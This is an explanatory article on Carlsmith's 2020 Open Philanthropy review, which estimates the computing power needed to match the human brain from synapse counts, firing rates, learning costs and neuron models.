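# The 2020 Open Philanthropy review of how much computing power matches the human brain

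## What the review asked and the facts it starts from

In September 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* This long review uses evidence about the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to think at a human level. Carlsmith measured that power in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second, where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

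A V100, a graphics chip that sold for around $10,000 in 2020, could do up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17. So if Carlsmith was right, machines with enough raw computing power to match the human brain already existed when he wrote.

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and how it should spend its money depends partly on when such AI might arrive, a question known as "AI timelines". One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some arguments for deriving a FLOP/s figure from how the brain works. Carlsmith set out to examine these arguments, but the project grew well beyond them, and he asks readers not to attribute his conclusions to Amodei.

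Earlier forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when available hardware would match the brain. But hardware does nothing without software, and the right software might be very hard to write. Both men knew this and had further arguments about it. In machine learning, producing the software also takes a lot of computing power. Engineers train a modern AI system by running it a huge number of times and adjusting it as they go, which takes far more computation than using the finished system. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo Zero, played nearly five million games against itself in training. A company could therefore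 own a machine that is easily fast enough to run a brain-sized model and still be nowhere near able to train one.

Training a system consists largely of running it, so the amounts of computation needed for the two are linked. In a shorter companion post, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that nobody would know how to code directly. If that's right, an estimate of the computation needed for training is also a rough measure of how hard the software is to get. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using this idea to build a forecast called the biological anchors model, and one of the inputs she wanted was an estimate of the computation needed to run a system that matches the brain.

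### Why count FLOP/s

Cotra's forecast is also the main reason the review measures computing power in FLOP/s. Carlsmith adds that using a single unit kept an already broad investigation manageable, and that the supply of FLOP/s has been one key contributor to recent progress in AI. But a computer also has to store and move information, and its arithmetic units do no work while they wait for data. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strength of every connection. He didn't have that much, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

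Carlsmith deals with this by assuming an idealised machine. It has enough memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move between parts of the machine) to keep all the arithmetic units busy, but not enough to look up every answer in a gigantic table. This assumption has become less realistic since 2020. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and the links between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. By their figures, peak FLOP/s have grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links. An AI system that works quite differently from a brain might have different bottlenecks. Still, a computer rated at 10^15 FLOP/s can't necessarily run a model that requires 10^15 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith warns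 against reading his estimates to mean that it can.

The claim is only that some amount of floating point arithmetic can perform the same tasks as the brain, which doesn't require the brain itself to do such arithmetic.

### What "enough" means

Carlsmith wants a number F such that, for any task the human brain can perform, a computer can perform it with F FLOP/s. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average peer reviewer's, and reading an English description of a complex software problem and writing working code for it within an hour. The question excludes consciousness, moral status and personal identity, at least to the extent that they are something other than turning inputs into outputs. Carlsmith assumes without argument that a sufficiently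 powerful ordinary computer could, in principle, do any task the brain can. Most scientists would agree, though some dispute it.

F also doesn't have to cover a "superbrain" that equals the best human at everything at once. As a stand-in for F, Carlsmith often talks about a "task-functional model", a computer model that performs tasks as well as a typical human brain, however it works inside. Human brains differ in size by as much as a factor of two, but that difference is too small to matter in an estimate made in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

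He explains the logic with an analogy to bridge-building. Suppose a town's builders want to put a brick bridge over the river and don't know whether they have enough bricks. The only bridge anyone knows of is an old one. If it's brick, they can count the bricks. If it's steel, they can try to work out how many bricks could replace that much steel. Either way, they might end up confident that, say, 100,000 bricks is enough. But they still wouldn't know the smallest number that would do, since a cleverer design might need far fewer, and one old bridge is little evidence of the limits of bridge-building.

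The phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent of the brain", like "the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge", doesn't mean anything until somebody says what they want to know. They might want the least computing power that could do the same tasks as the brain, the least that could do them in a brain-like way, or the least needed for a system that engineers could find by training. Those numbers could be very different.

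This makes the central claim easier to defend than it may sound. If someone built a system tomorrow that did everything a person can do on 10^12 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's 10^15 would still be enough, though more than necessary. To refute him, a critic would have to show that no program could do the job on 10^15 FLOP/s, which seems hard to do. He acknowledges that it is generally easier to show that some amount suffices than that it is strictly required. For some tasks, the amount that suffices might be close to the amount required. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources, but Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

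### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged particles flow in, causing a brief jump in voltage called a spike.

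The spike travels down the axon, whose branches meet other cells at junctions called synapses. When it reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, raising or lowering that neuron's voltage. The expected size of this effect is called the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think these changes underlie learning and memory. Brains also signal in other ways, including through chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue and through direct electrical connections between cells.

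Carlsmith starts from about 10^11 neurons in the human brain, with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total.

The neuron count is a rounding-up of 86 billion, from a 2009 study that gave neuroscience one of its most cited numbers. It rests on four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, went back to the data and asked how well four brains can pin down an average. Their mean was 86.1 billion and their standard deviation 8.1 billion. With so small a sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion either way, so the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women, and it gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The women's brains were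 lighter on average, but among those five, brain weight showed no clear relation to the number of neurons. (The older figure of 100 billion has no traceable source at all. It became the accepted number around 1991.)

Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, defends the standard figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses how difficult post-mortem work on human brains is and recommends caution in how people use the number. The disagreement barely matters for Carlsmith's purposes, because 61 billion and 99 billion both round to 10^11.

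The synapse count is the less certain of the two. The best measurement covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) found an average of 164 trillion synapses there in five young men. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, knew of no convincing estimates of synaptic density outside the cortex, and found that the popular range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses was repeated without citation. This gap is large because most neurons are outside the cortex. Of the brain's 86 billion neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues place 69 billion in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 16 billion in the cortex.

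Rough arithmetic still suggests that the popular range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses is sensible. The neocortex alone has 164 trillion, which is more than 10^14. Dividing that by its 16 billion neurons gives about 10,000 synapses per neuron, and if every neuron in the brain had that many, the total would be a little under 10^15. The figure of 10,000 is imprecise, since *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review article, lists three studies whose average counts of cortical neurons range from 10 to 21 billion. The true number of synapses is therefore probably somewhere in the range, but nobody knows where, and any estimate that assigns a fixed amount of computation to each synapse has the same tenfold uncertainty.

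### Earlier estimates

People had been turning numbers like these into estimates of the brain's computing power for decades. In 1988, Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled that up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second in 1999 and got 2 × 10^16, then in 2005 gave 10^19 as an upper bound for simulating a particular personality. The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom showed in 2008 how much the estimate depends on the level of detail. Their figures range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10^43 for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Attendees at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the level of detail needed to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The simplest estimates, which multiply synapses by firing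 rates, all fall between about 10^12 and 10^17. Carlsmith points out that they share one approach and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use, so if the approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

### How Carlsmith worked

Carlsmith's degrees are in philosophy, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Joe Carlsmith*, and he tells his readers that he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. (He left for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.) He therefore consulted over 30 experts, about 25 of whom he lists under neuroscience, and published summaries of the conversations, which the experts approved. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, for instance, summarizes conversations and electronic messages from the autumn of 2019 to the spring of 2020.

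The notes let a reader trace a judgement in the review back to the person who made it. These judgements are still not data, and Carlsmith openly gives weight to experts' intuitions and to factual claims he didn't check. His sample of experts also wasn't representative, because it depended on who was willing to talk, who recommended whom, and who had some connection to his professional and social circles. He thinks this plausibly tilted the group towards people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s requirements. That possible bias matters when he cites expert sympathy in support of a fairly low number.

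His probabilities are "credences", meaning degrees of personal confidence rather than frequencies or the output of a formula. He didn't think the science allowed anything firmer. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce specific worm behaviours, but these were still far from simulating a whole worm.

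With so little settled, a lot depends on where an expert places the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to start from simple neuron models that have had some success, and want a strong reason before they add anything. Others start from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and need just as much convincing to leave anything out. Carlsmith grants that the second approach may be a good way to do neuroscience. But he was asking how to bet now on where the science will end up, and proving that a simplification is safe will take a long time.

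## Counting the signals that arrive at synapses

The method Carlsmith takes most seriously, which he calls the mechanistic method, estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to match the brain's performance. The hard part is deciding how much detail is enough. A neuron contains a huge number of constantly interacting molecules. Simulating them all would take far too much computation, but most of that activity may make no difference to whether a person can review a paper or write code.

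Carlsmith deals with this by focusing on signals between cells. What happens inside a cell can affect task performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. (He first came across this idea through Amodei.) So a model that responds to incoming signals with the same outgoing signals as the real cell can replace that cell, even if the model leaves out nearly everything else. Replacing every cell that matters in this way produces a task-functional model.

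I find no fault with that as logic, but it settles less than it may seem to.

The premise doesn't limit how much computation goes into choosing the outgoing signals. A cell could use a very complicated process to produce a very simple output.

The method then adds up three costs:

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling

Standard neuron signalling covers what happens at a synapse when a spike arrives, plus the firing decision. The firing decision is how a neuron's inputs lead it to spike or not. Learning covers the lasting changes experience makes to these processes. The last term covers everything else, such as diffusing chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and Carlsmith guesses it adds little. He thinks 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough for the first two terms.

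### How often spikes arrive

Carlsmith counts spikes through synapses, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The number of these events per second is the number of synapses, 10^14 to 10^15, times the average rate at which neurons fire. He uses an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which is surprisingly low given that some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second.

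His main reason is energy. After each spike, the cell uses energy to pump charged particles back across its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support, and got an average of 0.16 per neuron per second. Even with parameters that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. By his figures, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does.

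Recordings from living brains suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10. But recordings may be biased towards active cells, since a neuron that hardly ever fires is easy to miss. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense. AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence and estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

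Energy seems the better guide here, because an energy budget includes neurons that rarely fire as well as active ones. But Lennie's figure is for the cortex, and Carlsmith applies it to the whole brain. Some neurons elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, don't fit the pattern of rarely firing.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average signals each receives per second gives a low estimate of 10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 signals per second and a high estimate of 10^15 × 1 = 10^15. If each signal takes one FLOP to process, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

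Two neuroscientists did similar calculations when they talked to Carlsmith. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory multiplied 10^10 neurons in the cortex by 1,000 connections each and one spike per second to get 10^13 FLOP/s, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019). Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania used the same number of connections per neuron, but counted the 10^11 neurons of the whole brain and assumed they fire 10 times a second. He got 10^15 multiplications per second, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), which is a hundred times Zador's figure even though they used the same method. If Lennie is right, Kording's firing rate is much too high, at least for the cortex.

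The table shows how much the firing rate matters. Its last column allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per event, which is Carlsmith's range.

| Average spikes per second | Events per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| 1 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| 10 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10^15 to 10^18 |
| 100 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^16 to 10^19 |

Carlsmith thinks 10 spikes per second is possible, though Lennie's estimate would have to be off by one or two orders of magnitude. He thinks 100 is too high, although some older estimates used it, including Nick Bostrom's 1998 figure of about 10^17 operations per second. With one spike per second, Bostrom's figure would have been about 10^15. The highest synapse counts and the highest firing rates may also be incompatible, because both draw on the same limited energy supply.

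### Why one addition might be enough

A program could store one number for a neuron's voltage and another for the strength of each of its synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program adds that synapse's strength to the voltage, which takes one FLOP. An inhibitory synapse has a negative strength, so the addition lowers the voltage.

A spike probably requires fewer than the two operations that an artificial neural network performs on each input, which are multiplying it by a weight and adding the result. A spike either happens or doesn't, so the multiplication would only ever be by one or zero. The inputs in an artificial network are also more like firing rates, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two operations per rate would be fewer than two per spike.

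Some practical evidence suggests that simple synapses can support useful behaviour. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo built SPAUN, a simulation with 6.5 million model neurons that performs perception, pattern recognition and motor control tasks. Models like his multiply each arriving spike by a weight, pass it through a filter that spreads its effect over time, and add the result to the neuron's input, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019). But a human brain has about 15,000 times as many neurons as SPAUN, and Eliasmith said the field was very far from being able to test what human-scale behaviour requires.

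The additions probably don't need to be very precise either. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, and the estimates Carlsmith collected for the brain are all far lower. In a 1999 textbook, the neuroscientist Christof Koch suggests 6 to 7 bits for quantities like a neuron's voltage, because noise obscures finer distinctions. In a 2015 study, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 levels. Other estimates go down to one bit or less, and some theorists cite experiments in which synapses seem to have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits, or 256 levels, would be adequate.

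### What the factor of 100 covers

Real synapses are unreliable. An arriving spike may not trigger the release of any transmitter, and the average probability of release varies from below 10 per cent at some synapses to above 90 per cent at others.

Carlsmith doubts that this randomness takes much computation to model. The probabilities seem to follow a fairly simple distribution, and Christiano thought a computer could sample from an approximation to it with little computation. The brain can also make a synapse reliable by giving it more release sites, which suggests that it often uses unreliable ones to save resources. Open Philanthropy reports that Eliasmith's models work with random synapses but need more of them, so he leaves the randomness out. Erik De Schutter, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in computationally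 complex ways.

Timing is a more serious complication. When transmitter binds to the receiving neuron, channels in the membrane open and then gradually close, so the synapse's conductance (how easily charged particles pass through these channels) rises and the effect of the spike fades only over some milliseconds. A single addition treats this effect as instantaneous, which could give wrong answers because whether a neuron fires can depend on whether the effects of several spikes overlap.

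In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assumed 40 FLOP per event for a synaptic response lasting 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. With 240 trillion synapses in the brain and 5 spikes per second, 50 FLOP per event comes to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he offered as a lower bound. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but he sets his own upper figure at 100 FLOP per event to cover the 40 and leave room for things he may have missed.

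The top of Carlsmith's range comes largely from one engineer's figure and a safety margin. Open Philanthropy notes that Zador didn't think models needed the details of synaptic conductances at all. There is also a mathematical reason to think 40 might be too many. If the effects at a group of synapses all have the same shape over time and add together, a program can sum the incoming spikes first and apply the filter once to the total, which gives the same answer as filtering each spike separately. This doesn't work if the synapses interact in more complicated ways, as some do, but 100 still looks high for an ordinary synapse, at least before accounting for learning.

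### Events or time-steps

All these figures depend on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps and update every synapse at every step, even if no spike has arrived.

A program that runs in steps of one millisecond needs 1,000 updates per second for each synapse, compared with 0.1 to 1 if it acts only when a spike arrives. At one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses then require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, so even the simplest possible model of a synapse needs at least as much computing power as the top of Carlsmith's range. No other choice in the calculation changes the answer as easily. Carlsmith says his estimate depends heavily on this choice, and he lists it first among the reasons the range might be too low.

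Shorter time steps require more computation. Neurons in the owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, and updating every synapse in a human brain that often would take 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But such precision may be rare, and the owl may get it by combining many less precise inputs.

The case for counting events is that a synapse needs no calculation when nothing about it has changed. Some simulations already work this way. One large cortical simulator from 2009 updates its neurons at every time-step but its synapses only when a spike arrives. Conventional AI hardware often wastes computation multiplying by zero, and some newer chips try to avoid this. Carlsmith regards the waste as an engineering problem that is irrelevant to how much computation the brain's tasks require.

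That seems right for a synapse whose strength stays fixed between spikes. It may also be right for some synapses whose strength changes. If a chemical trace fades at a steady rate, a program can wait for the next spike and use the elapsed time to calculate in one step how much of the trace is left. But if several quantities at a synapse keep influencing one another and no shortcut gives the result, the program may have to follow them step by step. This is most likely to happen during learning.

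### The cost of learning

Many tasks, such as tying shoelaces, require little or no learning once a person knows how to do them. But the brain can also learn new tasks, so an estimate of the computing power needed to match everything it can do has to include learning.

Experience strengthens or weakens synapses, sometimes for less than a second and sometimes for much longer. It also makes neurons easier or harder to excite, and causes new connections to grow and old ones to disappear.

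Many of the brain changes involved in learning are slow. By most estimates, an adult human brain gains at most a few hundred new neurons a day, if it gains any. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared and disappeared over two weeks. Compared with 10^14 synaptic events per second, changes this rare would take relatively little compute to model, even if each one took a great many FLOP. Some of the chemical signalling involved in learning takes seconds, and biologists call gene activation "rapid" when it happens within minutes.

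Carlsmith points out that the argument from slowness is incomplete, because changes to a synapse can be rare even if the process that determines whether they happen runs all the time. One well-known form of learning depends on the order in which two neurons fire and has to distinguish intervals of a few milliseconds. Some process in the synapse must therefore register timing at that scale, even if the lasting change comes much later.

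Another approach is to look at learning rules that people can already write down. The simplest are Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. Eliasmith often uses a version that also takes in an error signal and needs about three to five operations per synapse for each update. He told Carlsmith that the total depends on how often the updates happen. Updating only when a spike arrives takes roughly 3 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Updating every millisecond takes 3 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the choice between events and time-steps matters as much here as it did before.

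Modern AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent. The system produces an output, measures the error, and works backwards through the network to find how each connection should change. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so learning roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. According to Open Philanthropy, Kording thought the brain's learning also takes about as much computation as its processing, and two other experts favoured figures in the same range. Researchers disagree about whether the brain does anything like gradient descent. Zador is sceptical of the proposals for how it might, but Open Philanthropy notes that he too expected changes in synaptic strength to take only a small number of FLOP per event.

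Second-order learning methods, which take account of how the slope of the error is itself changing, need more computation, and the amount grows much faster with the size of the network. Carlsmith hadn't heard anyone argue that the brain uses them, and Christiano thought it extremely implausible. Other rules need less computation because they just make random changes and keep the ones that bring rewards, but they probably need more experience than people get.

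A model that Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi published in 2016 gives a better reason to expect that more computation is needed. If synapses change easily, new memories overwrite old ones, but if they resist change, the brain can't learn. Their model gives each synapse several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that it can take in new information without losing the old. When Christos Kaplanis and colleagues built this into AI systems that learn from rewards, the systems forgot less of what they had learned earlier. They added 30 variables per synapse, but their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Carlsmith gives a very uncertain range of 2 to 30 times the computation of a model with one variable per synapse.

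Evidence like this should change the estimate, because it shows a simple model failing at something the brain does and a more complex model doing better. Carlsmith says he could imagine similar arguments persuading him to raise his figures.

Carlsmith also tries to estimate the computation needed for learning from the brain's energy use. Lennie estimates that standard neuron signalling uses 54 per cent of the neocortex's energy: 28 per cent to maintain the resting voltage of neurons, 13 per cent to pump charged particles back after spikes, and 13 per cent for spiking itself. That leaves less than half for learning and everything else, which might suggest that learning no more than doubles the total computation. This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith more or less admits, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

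He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per event for learning, the same as for the arrival of a spike, though he thinks the true figure could be below 1. He explains in a note that he started from one FLOP per event and then saw how many complications an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover, so the match between the two ranges doesn't independently confirm either. Adding the estimates together instead of rounding would give about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a difference he considers too small to matter when the inputs are this rough.

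He is a little more definite in the appendix, on Coefficient Giving's website. His best guess is that short-term changes in synaptic strength alone need at least a few FLOP per event. The total could then stay below 10^15 FLOP/s only if there were fewer than about 3 × 10^14 events per second. That limit is well inside his range but excludes the top of it.

### Kording's case for ion channels

Kording objects that synapses may be the wrong thing to count. To improve a synapse, the brain has to work out how much that synapse contributed to the neuron's firing. He argues that if the brain can work out how to change a synapse, it can do the same for ion channels, the channels in a neuron's membrane, just as easily, so it probably adjusts both. There are considerably more ion channels than synapses, and the channels affect how synapses interact with one another. According to Open Philanthropy,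 he thinks neuroscientists pay little attention to this because current techniques are very bad at measuring how ion channels change.

On his high-end estimate, each neuron is equivalent to a three-layer neural network that trains itself internally. That multiplies his 10^15 operations per second by about 10^5 and gives 10^20, a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

The argument is clever, but it relies on the brain having used an opportunity just because it was available. An adjustment that takes no extra resources in the brain could still take a lot of computation to reproduce, so if Kording is right about ion channels, an estimate based on synapses could be far too low. But poor measurements also leave little direct evidence for his view. Carlsmith's general answer to such worries is that a possibility isn't the best guess just because it can't be ruled out. Kording said it was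 unclear where the brain falls within the various estimates of its computation, which differ by something like ten orders of magnitude, and he didn't present 10^20 as his answer either.

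## Modelling how a neuron decides to fire

A model that replaces a neuron has to process the spikes arriving at its synapses and also compute when the neuron fires. At first, the firing decision seems to add little computation, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought the computation for firing decisions would be "in the noise" compared with that for synapses.

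The estimate for synapses counts computation only when a spike arrives, which happens at each synapse once every one to ten seconds on average. A neuron's voltage keeps changing between spikes, so a program may have to update the neuron at every time-step, often 1,000 times a second or more. With one-millisecond steps, each neuron needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as each synapse, which offsets there being far fewer neurons than synapses. The brain's 10^11 neurons then need 10^14 updates a second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses. The total therefore depends on how much arithmetic each update takes.

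### Three models of a neuron

Carlsmith takes the computing power that several models need to simulate one neuron and scales it to 10^11 neurons. Three of these models set the bottom, middle and top of his range for firing decisions.

| Model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

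The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a common building block of AI systems that adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. It produces no spikes, so its output can at best represent a neuron's firing rate over roughly the last 10 milliseconds. The argument for using it to model a neuron is that networks of ReLUs can do very complex things, and engineers can often replace the ReLU with another simple non-linear function (one whose graph isn't a straight line) and still get a working system. This might mean that exactly how a neuron turns inputs into spikes matters less than having some non-linear step there. This is only a hint, since biological neurons could be doing something quite different.

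The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, treats the whole cell as a single compartment with one voltage and uses differential equations to track how easily different charged particles cross the membrane.

Some models fall between these two, producing spikes but ignoring the channels. In the simplest, called integrate-and-fire, inputs raise or lower a voltage, and the model fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. This takes about 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Izhikevich wrote that it can't reproduce some ordinary behaviour. For example, many real neurons fire quickly when an input begins and then slow down, and some wait longer before firing if the input is weak. His own model has two equations with a single non-linear term, and he reports that it can reproduce all of this behaviour using 13 FLOP per millisecond.

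Izhikevich also argues that a class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models differs from his only by a change of coordinates. If he's right, the 100 times more computing power that Hodgkin-Huxley needs adds very little. Another expert, Dong Song, told Carlsmith that the Hodgkin-Huxley channel equations are highly redundant, which also suggests that the extra computation adds little. But Izhikevich is the source of the computing estimates for both his own model and Hodgkin-Huxley, and Carlsmith didn't verify them.

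The length of the time step matters about as much as the choice of model. A factor of ten in the hundredfold difference between Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley comes from Hodgkin-Huxley's use of steps a tenth as long. A 1998 study found that, at least with standard methods of solving the equations, some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with very short steps, such as a thousandth of a millisecond. Steps that short would raise the Izhikevich total to 10^18 FLOP/s. But Eliasmith's SPAUN performs its tasks with integrate-and-fire neurons, and he typically uses steps of one millisecond.

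A program may also not need to update each neuron at every step. Christiano suggested that it could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate which spikes they would have produced. Sarpeshkar seems to go further in his estimate, which counts computation for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. He allows 1,200 FLOP each time, enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At his average of five spikes a second, 10^11 neurons would then need only 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

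Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary for matching what the brain can do, and suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view would agree. He uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure of 10^17 as his high estimate, the ReLU figure of 10^13 as his low one, and the Izhikevich figure of 10^15 as a reasonable default. His range for synapses is the same, though he reached it differently.

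### How well simple models predict spikes

The obvious way to test a neuron model is to give it the same input as a real neuron and compare the spikes. In 2009 Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud reported such a test of an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold. The model predicted 59.6 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, and 81.6 per cent of those of an interneuron, which acts on nearby cells.

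A score of 60 per cent is better than it sounds, because a neuron doesn't respond identically every time to the same input, so no model could predict every spike. In their 2012 review of the field, Naud and Gerstner counted only the predictable spikes. Simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of these for pyramidal cells and up to 100 per cent for some interneurons.

In these experiments, researchers injected current straight into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish. This bypasses the dendrites, where most of the complexity might be. Some tests don't involve a real neuron. In 2005 Romain Brette and Gerstner used a simple model to predict 96 per cent of the spikes in a more detailed computer model to within two milliseconds, but nobody really knows how good the detailed models are. De Schutter told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way yet to measure how a real neuron responds to a specific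 pattern of input across its synapses.

It isn't even clear how accurate a prediction has to be, because neuroscientists still disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters and when the average rate is enough. One argument for rates comes from a large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, in which altering a single spike completely reorganised the network's activity within half a second. A brain that relied on exact timing would presumably be just as fragile, yet real brains cope with a lot of noise. But some sensory systems clearly use precise timing. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

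He also points out that a model can predict a lot without capturing what matters. For example, someone could predict many features of a conversation, such as when people pause or raise their voices, without being able to produce one meaningful sentence.

That problem is smaller where researchers know what a circuit is for. The retina is the best-known case, and researchers have fitted both simple models and deep networks to it. In crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach produces rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well, but Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautioned that the real one also moves smoothly between different modes of operation, which most models can't do.

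A locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions is a more encouraging example. It seems to use elaborate electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body to compute a logarithm, a sum and a product, which a computer can do directly. When complicated biology implements a fairly simple function like this, only the function needs modelling.

A system that takes in and puts out little information isn't necessarily simple, although several experts thought neurons must be fairly simple for this reason. RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes, took around 900 years of processor time to factor. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second, which is more than enough to pose a problem of that size. Neurons presumably aren't factoring large numbers, but concluding this requires evidence about neurons rather than a count of bits.

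### What dendrites add

All three models in the table treat a neuron as a point, but a real neuron's inputs arrive all over a branching tree of dendrites and can affect one another before they reach the cell body. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. The researchers suggested that these spikes might account for most of the brain's energy use, which would mean they probably do something important.

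Dendrites can also do things that a point neuron can't. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of dendritic spike in human cells that is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and shrinks as the input gets stronger. In simulations, a dendrite with such spikes responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. This function, called exclusive or, can't be computed by a unit that only adds up its weighted inputs and applies a threshold, whatever the weights.

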